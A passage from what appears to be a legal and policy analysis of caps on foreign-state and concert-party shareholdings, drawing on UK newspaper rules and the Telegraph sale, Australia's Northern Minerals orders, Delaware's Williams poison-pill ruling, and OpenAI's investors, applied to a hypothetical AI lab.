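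Under the rules, a foreign power had influence if it held any shares or votes in the newspaper's owner, directly or indirectly, had any right to appoint or remove a director, or could otherwise influence the owner's policy "to any extent". The definition of a foreign power includes senior members of a foreign government acting in a private capacity. This ruled out the argument that such a person was only a private investor, which might otherwise have mattered in the Telegraph case. Lord Fox, a Liberal Democrat peer, told the Lords that the bid included a stake from a company ultimately controlled by a member of the UAE government.

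For indirect holdings, the 2024 Act counts "any stake" at each link in the chain. If a sovereign wealth fund owned 0.5% of a bank, and the bank owned 4% of a newspaper company, the fund would count as holding all of that 4%. The Takeover Code generally requires 30%, and the national security regime requires a majority. The law firm Clifford Chance objected to the "any stake" test when the government consulted on exceptions, saying the draft would not achieve its purpose unless the government changed it.

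### Fifteen per cent for each state, then for all states

Newspapers wanted investment, and sovereign wealth funds and public pension funds are among the world's largest investors. The previous government had proposed exceptions with thresholds of 5% and 10%. In May 2025 the Labour government chose a threshold of 15%, which applied only to state-owned investors. Foreign governments themselves still could not buy shares, and state-owned investors had to be passive, with no right to appoint or remove directors and no ability to influence the newspaper's policy.

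Ministers justified the figure partly by noting that it is below the level at which the CMA typically finds material influence. That would not have been enough by itself. In the Vodafone order, the government found that e&'s agreement with the company would give it material influence even though it held only 14.6%. The requirement to be passive rules out that kind of agreement.

The exception still left a gap. The 15% limit applied to all of one state's funds combined, but each state had its own limit. Two states could together have held 30% of a newspaper, enough to block a special resolution, and four could have held 60%. The law firm Wiggin explains that the funds could have owned a majority even without an organised agreement to influence the paper. None of the four states would have had the right to remove a director, but together they could have removed one, since company law requires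 only an ordinary resolution.

Baroness Stowell, a Conservative peer who had pressed for the original ban, called this an "intolerable prospect" in the Lords debate of 22 July 2025 (Westminster Brief, *Enterprise Act 2002 (Mergers Involving Newspaper Enterprises and Foreign Powers) Regulations 2025*, 2025). She accepted a 15% limit as long as it covered all states together. She also complained that she had advised ministers in May to withdraw the regulations and write a complete set. Lord Fox, who wanted the House to reject the regulations, pointed out that the consultation had received only four responses, three of them from parts of the newspaper industry that were almost certainly looking for foreign investors.

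Another peer asked why a foreign government would pay perhaps £500 million for the Telegraph when others would pay only £300 million, unless it was buying influence. The eventual sale to a private German publisher for £575 million weakens that argument. A high price may still be a reason to look more closely at an investor, but it is poor evidence of motive when bidders value the same company so differently.

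The government called the risk of several states buying stakes "remote" but agreed to remove it. It refused to withdraw the first regulations, saying newspapers and investors needed certainty, and they passed in July. Its July draft of a second set, *The Enterprise Act 2002 (Mergers Involving Newspaper Enterprises and Foreign Powers)* (2025), counted the holdings of different states' funds "as if they were a single holding". The government later changed some of the wording but kept the policy. The new rules came into force on 31 January 2026, and the combined limit for all states applies retrospectively from 13 March 2024, according to CMS's *Further reforms to foreign state investment rules for UK newspapers*.

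The limit across all states is a category cap. Until 2002, Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems had a category cap that covered all foreign holdings, not just those of states, and was more than three times as high.

### The exception for small listed stakes

A fund can comply with a cap on the combined stakes of several states only if it knows what the other states hold. Shareholders in listed companies often need to disclose their stakes only above a threshold such as 5%. A fund that bought 15% of a listed newspaper group could therefore break the law because of another state's undisclosed 2% stake.

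The government responded by letting a fund ignore stakes of 5% or less held by other states' funds in a listed company. The UK government's *Government response to the consultation on the draft Enterprise Act 2002* (2025) explains that private companies get no such exception because they are more likely to know who their small investors are. One respondent objected that this would distort competition between listed and private newspaper groups.

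The exception reopens part of the gap. If funds from eleven states each bought 5% of a listed newspaper group, each could ignore the other ten, and together they would hold 55%. Lord Parkinson, for the Conservatives, raised the possibility of misuse in the Lords debate of 2 December 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Enterprise Act 2002 (Mergers Involving Newspaper Enterprises and Foreign Powers) (No. 2)*, 2025). The minister, Baroness Twycross, replied that such holdings were too small to confer influence in their own right. That is true of each holding separately, but the same could have been said of the 15% stakes that the government had just agreed to add together. The better defence is that eleven states are much less likely than four to invest in the same newspaper.

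A state-owned investor that acquires a direct holding of more than 5% must now notify the culture secretary and publish the details within 14 days. If it misses the deadline, it loses the exception, and the culture secretary must intervene even if the stake is only 6%.

### What happened to the Telegraph

The ban left RedBird IMI unable to take over the papers it had paid for. In 2025 RedBird, the American partner in the venture, proposed a new £500 million deal in which IMI, the Abu Dhabi side, would hold no more than 15%. RedBird withdrew after six months without government approval. DMGT, which owns the Daily Mail, then made a bid, which the culture secretary sent for review on competition and public interest grounds in February 2026. She chose not to examine foreign state influence (Tobitt, 2026, *Nandy launches competition probe into DMGT's Telegraph takeover*).

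On 14 April 2026 the culture secretary allowed RB Investco, which held the option to buy the Telegraph, to sell it to Axel Springer, the German publisher of Bild and Politico. According to the Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *Proposed sale of the Telegraph to Axel Springer update* (2026), she was not minded to intervene under the foreign state regime or the ordinary media merger rules. Axel Springer completed the purchase on 30 June 2026.

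The law therefore prevented Abu Dhabi from taking over the Telegraph, but the paper spent three years without a permanent owner. Lord Moore, a long-serving Telegraph journalist, told the Lords in December that delay was the greatest power of bureaucracy. The Telegraph remained profitable enough to attract several bidders in that time. A frontier lab that could not close a funding round for three years might have to stop training new models, so under a cap for AI companies, investors would need a clear answer on whether their stakes were allowed before they paid.

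### Example Lab under both regimes

The three state funds together hold 22% of Example Lab, which would breach a 15% cap like the one for newspapers. The suppliers' combined stake is larger but would not normally count toward the cap.

| Investors | Votes | National security regime | Newspaper-style cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A's two funds | 16% | Review if State A has material influence | Breach |
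| All three state funds, with no contact | 22% | Review of each state separately | Breach |
| State B's fund alone, with a board seat | 6% | Review if it has material influence | Breach, because it is not passive |
| Three suppliers, with no contact | 29% | Probably review of each separately | Not covered |
| Three suppliers that co-ordinate | 29% | Approval needed for the purchase that passes 25% | Not covered |

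Under the July 2025 rules, only State A would have been over the limit, and it could have complied by selling 1% of the lab. Under the present rules, that sale would leave the states with a combined 21%, and they would have to reduce their holdings by another six points. Proving that its two funds were independent would not help State A, because the cap covers every state's funds regardless.

The outcome for a particular fund could depend on when it bought. If State A's first fund and State B's fund had invested first, they would have held 14% between them, and State A's second fund would have pushed the total over the cap by buying its 8%. If both of State A's funds had invested first, they would have held 16%, and State B's fund could not have bought any shares.

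If the lab floated, State A would have 12.8% and State B 4.8% after the share issue described earlier. State A could ignore State B's stake because it would be below 5% of a listed company. State A would then be within the 15% cap, even though the two states would together hold 17.6% of the lab.

The suppliers would be exempt from the cap only if no state had a stake in them. Under the "any stake" test in the 2024 Act, a 1% holding by State B in the first cloud provider would attribute the provider's whole 12% to State B, for a total of 18%. Sovereign wealth funds own small stakes in most large listed companies, including the biggest chip makers and cloud providers. If Parliament copied the newspaper rules for AI without changing the "any stake" test, it could treat almost every large technology company as a state investor, and the labs would lose the suppliers that have been most willing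 to finance them.

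## Northern Minerals: Australia's action against linked small shareholders

At Northern Minerals, a listed Australian company developing a rare-earths mine, the Australian government faced a changing group of little-known companies and individuals, none of which seems to have held 10% in its own name. In the first Telegraph bid, by contrast, the British government knew that Abu Dhabi was the backer. Before Australia could act against a holder with less than 3% of Northern Minerals, it had to treat that holder as linked to a larger one.

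The mine would produce dysprosium and terbium, which go into magnets for electric vehicles and weapons. China produces almost 99% of the world's dysprosium, according to company figures in Japan Today's *Australia orders China-linked investors to sell stakes in rare earths firm*.

### Two investors and the 10% threshold

In August 2022 Yuxiao Fund, a Singapore company with 9.98% of Northern Minerals, asked for permission to raise its stake to 19.9%. On 15 February 2023 the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, who decides on foreign investment, refused and directed Yuxiao not to go above 9.98%. According to the Australian Treasury's *Concise statement* (2025), which sets out the government's case in a later lawsuit, Indian Ocean International Shipping and Service Company, from the United Arab Emirates, bought about 2.84% of Northern Minerals between May 2022 and March 2023.

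A 2.84% stake would normally be too small for a national security review. The Treasurer argued that Indian Ocean was an "associate" of Yuxiao, and that the law therefore counted Yuxiao's shares towards Indian Ocean's interest. On the government's figures, the two stakes total about 12.8%. An interest above 10% is a "direct interest", which the Treasurer can review after the purchase. If he finds the result contrary to national security, he can order the investor to sell.

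The 2023 refusal limited Yuxiao's percentage stake in Northern Minerals, not the number of shares it could own, and the company kept issuing new shares. Yuxiao bought another 80 million in September 2023. If it still had its original 485 million, the purchase would have brought its stake to only about 9.6% of the roughly 5.9 billion shares then in issue. The Treasurer later ordered it to sell the 80 million anyway.

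### Who is an associate

Under section 6 of the Foreign Acquisitions and Takeovers Act 1975, associates include relatives, business partners, a company and its senior officers, and a company and anyone with a stake of at least 20% in it. People who act in concert on an investment that the Act covers are also associates, even if they are not seeking control, which the Takeover Code would require.

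Investors owned by the same state are associates too, with no exception like the Takeover Panel's for funds that operate independently.

None of the investors at Northern Minerals was openly a state body, so the government had to link them in some other way. In its court statement, it asserts that Indian Ocean was an associate of Yuxiao, but it does not say which relationship connected them or give any evidence. The academic Chen Hong complains in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that Australia has never publicly specified the security risks these investors pose (Qi, 2026, *Australia's curb on Chinese rare-earth investors raises geopolitical risks*). A government may have good reasons to keep its intelligence secret, but outsiders then cannot judge whether it linked the right people.

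### The 2024 orders

The Treasurer began reviewing Indian Ocean's purchases in February 2024, about four months after Northern Minerals raised its concerns with the government. On 2 June, *Foreign Acquisitions and Takeovers (Disposal of Interests in Northern Minerals Limited) Orders* (Chalmers, 2024) directed five holders to sell 613.6 million shares, or 10.4% of the company according to the Albany Advertiser. They had until 2 September to sell to people who were not their associates.

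| Holder | Shares to sell | When it bought them |
|---|---|---|
| Black Stone Resources | 166,666,667 | 6 September 2023 |
| Indian Ocean | 165,035,368 | May 2022 to March 2023 |
| Xi Wang | 101,871,597 | 6 September to 25 October 2023 |
| Ximei Liu | 100,000,000 | 6 September 2023 |
| Yuxiao Fund | 80,000,000 | 6 September 2023 |

Four of the five bought on the same day, which looks suspicious, but the orders describe only Indian Ocean's purchases as made through brokers. The others may have bought in a share issue or a private sale, where it is normal for several investors to complete their purchases on one date.

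### Where the shares went

On 22 or 23 July 2024, Indian Ocean transferred its entire holding in Northern Minerals to Jing Tian, its only director and shareholder. She returned the shares on 30 July and received them again on 6 August. Later that month she transferred all 100 of her shares in Indian Ocean to Ning Lyu, who replaced her as director. By the deadline, Jing Tian held the Northern Minerals shares but no longer owned or ran Indian Ocean.

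The Treasurer sued in June 2025, arguing that the relevant relationship was the one on the dates of the transfers. The Federal Court agreed that both transfers to Tian had breached the order. Its ruling of 30 January 2026, reproduced in Northern Minerals' *Court orders $14 million penalty for breach of Treasurer's orders* (2026), fined Indian Ocean A$10 million and Tian A$4 million. The case was the first a Treasurer had brought under the foreign investment laws since their introduction in 1975, according to the Australian Treasury's *Foreign investors penalised for breach of Australian laws* (2026).

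This was a very easy case of its kind, because a company's sole director and owner is clearly its associate and the share register showed the director's name. The court's declarations do not cover the harder question of whether Indian Ocean and Yuxiao were associates.

Three of the other holders, Black Stone, Wang and Liu, sold 361,538,264 shares to the company Hong Kong Ying Tak, exactly 7 million fewer than the Treasurer had told them to sell. Mining Monthly's *Northern Minerals finally clear of mysterious China-linked investors* reported in 2025 that, according to Northern Minerals, the last of the five had complied. Anyone who only checked whether the five names had left the register could have reached the same conclusion.

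The Treasurer later decided that he had reason to believe these transfers had also breached the orders. Northern Minerals' *Treasurer makes Interim Directions preventing transfer or voting* (2026) reports that he barred Ying Tak from voting or selling the shares, about 3.8% of the company, until after the next annual general meeting. No court has ruled on these transfers, and the published directions do not explain how Ying Tak was linked to the sellers. Reuters' *Northern Minerals says Australia blocks Hong Kong investor from voting* (2026) found no telephone number or email address for Ying Tak in Hong Kong's companies registry.

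### Six more holders

On 17 May 2026 the Treasurer ordered six holders to sell a further 17.58% of Northern Minerals by 2 July. The company's *Treasurer Issues New Disposal Orders over ~ 17.6% of NTU Shares* (2026) gives the amounts and attaches the orders, which contain the purchase dates.

| Holder | Stake to sell | When it bought the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Real International Resources | 6.48% | September 2023 to February 2025 |
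| Qogir Trading & Service | 5.48% | September 2024 to January 2026 |
| Vastness Investment Group | 2.84% | 24 September 2024 |
| Chuanyou Cong | 1.36% | December 2025 to January 2026 |
| Hong Kong Ying Tak | 1.00% | 13 November 2024 |
| Zhongxiong Lin | 0.42% | 24 September 2024 |

Real first bought shares on 6 September 2023, the same day that four of the five earlier holders bought, but the 2024 orders did not mention this purchase. Qogir started buying on 2 September 2024, the deadline for those five to sell. Vastness and Lin both bought on 24 September. The orders do not name the sellers, so the dates do not prove that shares passed from the old holders to the new ones.

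Including Ying Tak's frozen shares, the Treasurer's measures in 2026 covered 21.4% of Northern Minerals, about twice the share covered in 2024. The government had probably missed some linked holders in 2024, since Real was already a shareholder in 2023. The first orders had probably not stopped the buying either, since Cong did not buy until December 2025.

Most of the shares were still registered in the same names after the July deadline. Northern Minerals' *Federal Treasurer makes Interim Directions preventing voting* (2026) reports that on 13 July the Treasurer barred Ying Tak, Real and Qogir from voting the shares they had failed to sell. The ban could cover up to about 13% of the votes, on top of the earlier 3.8%.

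Each direction also requires Northern Minerals not to recognise the votes. That makes it much easier to enforce than an order to sell, which needs the cooperation of a shareholder in Hong Kong or the British Virgin Islands. The Australian company only has to leave the votes out of its count. But the shareholder keeps its shares and any gain in their value, and the company still has a large block of owners it does not want and cannot remove.

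By October 2026 the government was considering a more drastic remedy, nationalisation. UA.News' *Minister King says nationalization of Northern Minerals in Australia is possible*, citing ABC News, reports that Resources Minister Madeleine King called it one of the options. She also indicated that the investors had not paid their fines, and said the uncertainty was holding back the mine.

### Who noticed, and how long it took

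Each time, Northern Minerals itself referred its concerns to the Treasury's foreign investment division, first in October 2023 and again in November 2025. After the July 2026 deadline, it told the division that most of the shares covered by the May orders were still held in the same names. A company knows more about its shareholders than most regulators do, because it can see new names appear, compare dates and addresses, and remember who has asked for what.

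The board had its own reasons to report the shareholders. It was seeking money from the US Export-Import Bank and support from the Australian government, and it said that a share register in line with Australia's security interests was critical to its funding. It also faced a challenge from a shareholder. Northern Minerals' *Notices received under sections 203D and 249D of the Corporations Act* (2026) reports that Vastness, which held more than 5%, demanded a general meeting in January 2026 to replace the chair. Vastness later withdrew the demand. The board had made its referral two months before the demand, so it was not retaliating, but a board under attack has a reason to describe its opponents as a security threat. The government therefore needs to check such reports independently.

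An AI lab's board, by contrast, might have little reason to draw attention to suspicious shareholders if they were also paying for its next data centre.

Enforcement was slow at first and then became quicker.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Indian Ocean's first purchase, May 2022 | Order to sell, June 2024 | 25 months |
| Indian Ocean's first transfer to Tian, July 2024 | Court penalties, January 2026 | 18 months |
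| Deadline for the 2024 orders, September 2024 | Freeze on Ying Tak's shares, April 2026 | 19 months |
| Deadline for the 2026 orders, 2 July 2026 | Ban on voting, 13 July 2026 | 11 days |

The government acted quickly in July 2026 because it had already specified the holders and the number of shares. It took much longer whenever it first had to discover that a new holder was connected to an old one. Meanwhile, a court let Northern Minerals postpone its 2025 annual general meeting until the end of June 2026, and by mid-July the meeting had still not taken place.

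Moving shares to a new nominee, a holder that acts for somebody else, would be harder at a private lab, because the articles usually let the board refuse a transfer. But Tian's sale of Indian Ocean shows another route. A state fund that held its shares in Example Lab through a subsidiary could sell the subsidiary instead. The register would show the same name, and the board could not refuse the sale unless the articles also covered changes in who owns a shareholder.

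### Australia's test for state investors

Australia also has a rule for investors that states own in part. Under the Foreign Acquisitions and Takeovers Regulation 2015, a company became a "foreign government investor" in either of two cases:

- One foreign state and its associates held at least 20% of the company.
- Several foreign states and their associates together held at least 40% of it.

Like the British cap on state investors in newspapers, the 40% test adds up the holdings of different states without requiring proof that they cooperate. Its consequence is milder, because a foreign government investor may still invest in Australia but needs approval for many purchases that a private buyer could make without it. Australia relaxed the test in 2021 for states with no influence over the company's investment or operating decisions.

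The test classifies the company making an investment and does not limit who may own it. It would therefore apply to Example Lab if the lab wanted to buy, say, an Australian data-centre operator. State A's two funds hold 16% of the lab, which is below the 20% threshold. All three state funds together hold 22%, but they belong to two states, so the 40% threshold applies and is not met.

Those results assume that State A has no associates among the other shareholders.

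| Holdings counted together | Votes | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A's two funds | 16% | 20% | Not met |
| All three state funds, not cooperating | 22% | 40% | Not met |
| All three state funds, acting in concert | 22% | 20% | Probably met |
| State A's funds and the first cloud provider, if State A owns 20% of the provider | 28% | 20% | Probably met |

If State A and State B acted in concert, State B's fund would be State A's associate, and its 6% would count towards the 20% test. Proving that they cooperated would therefore halve the percentage needed. The cloud provider would count because a 20% stake makes a company an associate. That threshold is lower than in the Takeover Code or Britain's national security law.

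If Example Lab were Australian, the Treasurer could use the direct interest rule that he applied to Indian Ocean. Funds of the same state are associates, so State A's combined 16% would exceed the 10% threshold. The threshold falls to 5% for an investor that also has a business agreement with the company, so the chip supplier (8%) and the two cloud providers (12% and 9%) would probably each have a direct interest through their supply contracts. The Treasurer could review all three without showing that any of them had spoken to the others.

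## Williams Companies: a concert definition struck down in Delaware

Most frontier labs are American companies, and many are Delaware corporations. American law treats shareholders as a group for several purposes, usually only when they have an agreement or arrangement with each other. In 2020 Williams Companies, a Delaware corporation that runs gas pipelines, adopted a definition of acting in concert that was broad enough to cover shareholders who had agreed on nothing. Judge Kathaleen McCormick of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears most disputes about the state's corporations, struck it down in *The Williams Companies Stockholder Litigation* (2021).

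### Groups that have to disclose their shares

Section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act requires investors to disclose stakes above 5% in companies with registered shares, most of which are listed. Investors who agree to act together in buying, holding, voting or selling the shares count as one group, even if they are not seeking control. If Example Lab were a listed American company, an agreement between its two cloud providers to vote against new data centres would probably make them a group with a 21% stake.

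The group would only have to file publicly, and it could keep its shares and buy more. Later purchases by one member count as purchases by the whole group, according to Jenner & Block's *SEC Amends Schedules 13D and 13G Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rules*.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, proposed a rule that people who "act as" a group are a group, but did not adopt it, as Thompson Coburn's *Final Rules Issued Amending SEC Schedules 13D and 13G Beneficial Ownership Reporting* explains. The SEC instead issued guidance with its final rule, *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023). Sullivan & Cromwell's *SEC Adopts Rule Amendments Beneficial Ownership Reporting* notes that the SEC left the rules unclear on whether a group needs an express or implied agreement, so the answer still depends on the facts of each case. The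 SEC did cut the time for the main disclosure from ten days to five business days.

### Control groups in Delaware

Delaware law restrains shareholders who control a company, because they could use their power to make it sign contracts that favour them. In March 2025 the state added a definition of a "control group" to its corporation law. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), the term covers people who control the company together, but not individually, through "an agreement, arrangement, or understanding". To count as controlling, shareholders without a majority need at least 33.3% of the votes and the power to exercise managerial authority over the business, as Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of DGCL Amendments Adopted as SB 21* explains.

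Example Lab's three suppliers hold 29%, so they would fall short of that percentage even if they signed a voting agreement. If State B's fund joined them, the four would have 35%. They would be a control group if they also had power over the lab's management, and other shareholders could then challenge the lab's chip and cloud contracts with them in court. Under section 144 of Delaware's corporation law, the lab could protect a contract by having a committee of at least two disinterested directors negotiate and approve it, by winning a vote of the disinterested shareholders, or by proving that the contract was fair.

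Delaware's rule therefore deals directly with supply contracts, which the Takeover Code mostly ignores. But it leaves the suppliers' shares and votes alone.

Courts have often refused to infer a control group from a shared interest. In *Patel v. Duncan*, a shareholder alleged that two private equity funds had agreed to push through two unfair deals, each benefiting one of the funds. The court dismissed the claim, applying a test that requires signs of "an actual agreement, although it need not be formal or written" (Morris James, 2021). In an earlier Delaware Court of Chancery case, *Jeffrie J. Silverberg v. Shan Padda* (2019), shareholders alleged that several venture capital funds had a long and close history of investing together. Many funds that invest in AI labs have a similar history.

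In February 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court rejected a constitutional challenge to the 2025 definition, according to JD Supra's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026). The courts have only begun to apply the new protections for contracts. Debevoise's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Significant Ruling on Amended Section 144* (2026) describes a 26 August decision in which the judge refused, at an early stage of the case, to treat a deal as protected.

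In a 2026 case under the older law, a court ruled that an investor with 26.4% of a company was not its controller, although it thought a stake of that size would support a presumption of control under most statutes (Foley & Lardner, *Guilbeau v. Footprint Int'l Holdco, Inc*, 2026). It counted against control that the company had other large shareholders and an agreement that fixed who could appoint directors, and that nobody alleged the investor had coordinated with others. The new definition does not apply to lawsuits already pending on 17 February 2025 (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026).

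### Foreign investors acting together

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. Its rules define control, in eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, as the power to decide important matters, such as budgets, major contracts and the handling of secret technical information. Investors can have that power through "formal or informal arrangements to act in concert". When there are several foreign investors, CFIUS considers whether they have such an arrangement, whether they are related and whether the same state controls them.

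The regulation gives an example very similar to Example Lab. An American investor owns half of a company, and five unrelated foreign investors own 10% each. The five control the company if they financed their investment jointly and vote as a block under an informal arrangement, but not if they have no arrangement. The same would probably be true of Example Lab's six foreign investors, who together hold 51%, if the lab were American.

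CFIUS would consider State A's two funds together because they belong to the same state, but their combined 16% would not be control unless it let them decide important matters. The regulation does not mention funds from different allied states.

A single investor with a small stake can also have control. In two other examples, a foreign investor with 7% controls a company because it can end significant contracts, and one with 9% does because it can veto the dismissal of senior executives. The chip supplier, with 8%, would be in the same position if it had either right. But CFIUS's definition covers only foreign investors, so the 29% held by the chip supplier and cloud providers would not count if they were American companies under American control.

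The definition also lists a special share as a means of control. If the British government held one with wide vetoes in Example Lab, CFIUS might treat Britain as controlling the lab when the lab tried to buy an American company.

### The Williams plan

Williams handles about 30% of America's natural gas. In early 2020 the pandemic and an oil price war cut its share price by about 55%, although its business had barely changed. Charles Cogut, a director and retired takeover lawyer, worried that activist investors would buy cheap shares and distract the managers. He proposed a shareholder rights plan, or poison pill, which he later called "the nuclear weapon of corporate governance" at trial.

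If an investor acquires more than a set percentage of a company, a poison pill lets every other shareholder buy new shares for less than they are worth. Suppose an investor crosses the threshold by acquiring 20 of a company's 100 shares, and the other shareholders buy one new share for each they hold. The investor's stake falls from 20% to 20 / 180 = 11.1%, and its shares lose value. Investors therefore stop below the threshold or negotiate with the board.

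The board adopted the plan on 19 March 2020, for one year and without a shareholder vote. It set the threshold at 5%, when only 2% of such plans had a threshold below 10%. Options and warrants counted towards the 5%.

The acting-in-concert clause was broader than the definition in section 13(d) because it covered shareholders who knowingly acted "in parallel" or towards a common goal, with or without an agreement. Their conduct had to relate to changing or influencing control of the company, and each had to be aware of the other's conduct and take it into account. The board also needed one additional factor, but this could be as ordinary as exchanging information or attending meetings.

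The plan also had a "daisy chain" rule, which treated anyone acting in concert with one shareholder as acting in concert with that shareholder's other partners. If A cooperated with B, and B separately cooperated with C, the plan added together the shares of all three, even if A had never heard of C.

A drafting mistake made the plan's exemption for passive investors narrower than the directors intended, because the wording required an investor to meet all three of its conditions. One condition ruled out any investor that sought to direct the company's "management and policies". Even on the company's more generous reading, the exemption covered at most three shareholders, the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. BlackRock emailed the company to criticise the plan on the day it was announced, and McCormick thought that email alone would have disqualified BlackRock.

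The clause exempted directors and officers acting in those roles, so they could organise support among shareholders while their opponents could not.

### Why the court struck it down

Two shareholders sued, one of them a pension fund for police and firefighters. Delaware judges normally defer to directors' business decisions, but they examine defences against shareholders more strictly, because the directors may be trying to keep their jobs. Under the stricter test, named after the 1985 case *Unocal*, directors must show that they had reasonable grounds to see a threat and that their response was proportionate.

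The directors named three threats:

- Activists might try to influence the company while its share price was low.
- They might pursue short-term profits or distract the managers.
- They might buy more than 5% quickly, before the disclosure rules revealed them.

McCormick rejected the first threat because directors cannot justify a defence by claiming that shareholders would otherwise vote unwisely. On the second, she left open whether short-term aims or distraction could ever be a sufficient threat, but held that a hypothetical one was not. It was hypothetical because the board knew of no activist buying shares. She assumed, without deciding, that the third was legitimate.

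The strongest evidence for the plan was the company's experience with two hedge funds that each bought slightly less than 5% of Williams in 2011. The funds' leaders joined the board in 2014 and later took part in a failed attempt to replace the chief executive. The company told investors that the two funds together had reached 9.96%. But the directors had not discussed this history when they adopted the plan, and Cogut testified that it had not motivated them, so they could not rely on it to defend the plan.

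The response was also out of proportion to the third threat. Academics had proposed milder plans to reveal secret purchases. One had a 5% threshold and exempted any investor who disclosed its stake within two days. Another, with a threshold of about 5%, applied only to buyers who had not yet disclosed, and counted investors together only if they had an express agreement. The Williams plan did not exempt investors simply for disclosing their stakes, and it could count investors together without an express agreement.

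McCormick considered the concert clause a worse problem than the 5% threshold, because a 5% stake in Williams was still worth about $650 million. Jones Day's *Delaware Chancery Court Strikes 5% Poison Pill With "Extreme" Features* (2021) also attributes the pill's failure mainly to the clause, and does not regard the judgment as a radical change in the law, which mostly favours poison pills.

McCormick adapted an example by the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock to show what the clause would discourage. In it, Remus and Lupin each own 3% of Williams. Remus writes to the company asking for environmental and social measures, and threatens to buy more shares and campaign to replace directors if it refuses. Lupin, who agrees with him, probably could not discuss the letter with Remus, the board or another shareholder without triggering the plan. Remus could not safely ask other shareholders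 whether they would support him, which investors usually do before they pay for a campaign.

The company answered that its board would never use the plan in such a case. McCormick replied that shareholders have to act on what the board *could* do. The evidence that the plan had silenced anyone was weak, because it came mainly from an expert witness, and one of the plaintiffs knew of no shareholder who had held back. McCormick said the plan itself might have caused the absence of activism. That is plausible, though it makes the effect very hard to measure.

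The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision on 3 November 2021 in *The Williams Companies, Inc. v. Wolosky*, a short order that adopted the lower court's reasons.

### What carries over to a special share

The judgment would not make a special share with a wide concert clause invalid. The Williams directors imposed their plan on the shareholders. If a lab's shareholders voted to put a special share in its constitution, or bought their shares knowing it was there, the court would have less reason to suspect that directors were protecting themselves. A government can also have good grounds to act before any particular investor appears, because an investor may already have copied a lab's models by the time the government can identify the threat.

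The answer could be different if the board acted alone. Some Delaware companies' certificates of incorporation let the board create new classes of shares and choose their rights. If a lab's directors used that power to give a friendly government a special share while investors were campaigning to remove them, a court might well apply the *Unocal* test. British courts do not use that test, but they can ask whether directors used their powers for a proper purpose.

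McCormick's objections to the wording apply whether a board or a minister judges the investor's conduct. An investor deciding whether to call another shareholder needs to know what the call might lead to. The uncertainty may be worse with a minister, who can keep the reasons for a decision secret.

A vague clause does more harm when the penalty is harsher. A duty to notify the government would discourage few conversations, but an investor that might have to sell its shares, as under BAE Systems' article, may decide not to talk to other shareholders at all. At an AI lab, the threat of a forced sale could discourage pension funds from jointly pressing the directors to test models more carefully before release.

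### Example Lab with a Williams-style clause

Suppose Example Lab were a listed Delaware company with the same shareholders and a poison pill that counted their existing shares. Each of the six foreign investors would exceed a 5% threshold alone, so a 15% threshold would be a better test of the concert clause. Suppose also that a British pension fund holds 4% of the lab, part of the 49% in British hands.

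| What the shareholders do | Williams-style clause | Test that requires an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both cloud providers agree on a new board | Counts 21% | Counts 21% |
| State B's fund agrees on a new board with the first cloud provider, and separately discusses replacing the chair with the pension fund | Counts all three, 22% | Counts State B's fund and the cloud provider, 18% |
| The three suppliers hear each other criticise the chair at an investor conference, then all vote for a replacement | Could count 29% | Counts each separately |
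| The three suppliers each threaten to raise prices if the lab builds its own data centres | Probably counts each separately | Counts each separately |

The clause would wrongly catch the pension fund in the second case. The fund wanted a new chair, perhaps because it thought the lab careless about safety, and had one conversation with another shareholder that happened to have a secret partner. If the owners of the other 78 shares each bought one new share for every one they held, the pension fund's stake would fall from 4% to 4 / 178 = 2.2%. The fund could not use an exemption like the one at Williams, which required a filing that investors normally make only above 5%. A test that requires an agreement would still catch State B's fund and the cloud provider.

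The third case is the only one in which the wider clause catches suppliers that the narrower test would miss. A government might welcome that, because the suppliers may have understood each other well without agreeing on anything. But the chair may also have been bad at the job. If State A's two funds and the pension fund had attended the same conference and voted the same way, the clause could have added their 20% to the suppliers' 29%. The more shareholders had turned against the chair, the larger the supposed concert party would be. The founders, meanwhile, could organise votes to keep the chair without triggering the clause, as long as they were acting as directors.

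Like the Takeover Code's definition, the clause concerns control of the company, so it would probably not cover the threats in the fourth case, even if the suppliers had planned them together. A Williams-style clause is broad, but it would restrict a pension fund that wanted a new chair more than it would restrict three suppliers that wanted to keep the lab dependent on them.

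## OpenAI: Microsoft, SoftBank, Nvidia, Amazon and state funds

OpenAI has the same kinds of investor as Example Lab. Microsoft, its largest outside shareholder, and Amazon also rent it computing power. Nvidia sells the chips that run its models, and Abu Dhabi has bought shares through its investment company MGX. The Takeover Code does not apply to OpenAI, which is a Delaware company whose shares do not trade on any market. If it were a UK listed company, the Panel would find several investors with strong reasons to want the same things, but very few links between them that are covered by its presumptions.

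### Who owns what

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* notes that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit at the top of the group, kept control. The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, although OpenAI put the Foundation's stake at only about 26% at the time, less than Microsoft's stake of about 27%.

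These percentages measure economic interest and do not reliably show voting power. According to Game Industry Library (2026), which summarises Microsoft's accounts, the 27% is an "as-converted" figure, so it counts convertible securities as if they were already ordinary shares. Even a much larger stake would not let Microsoft choose the board while the Foundation has that power.

Microsoft's percentage stake has since fallen, to 25% in June 2026 and 24% in September, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reading of the accounts. Microsoft did not explain the fall, but the likely cause is the funding round that OpenAI completed in March. Investors committed $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, which includes the new money. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion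 valuation* (2026) lists $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor.

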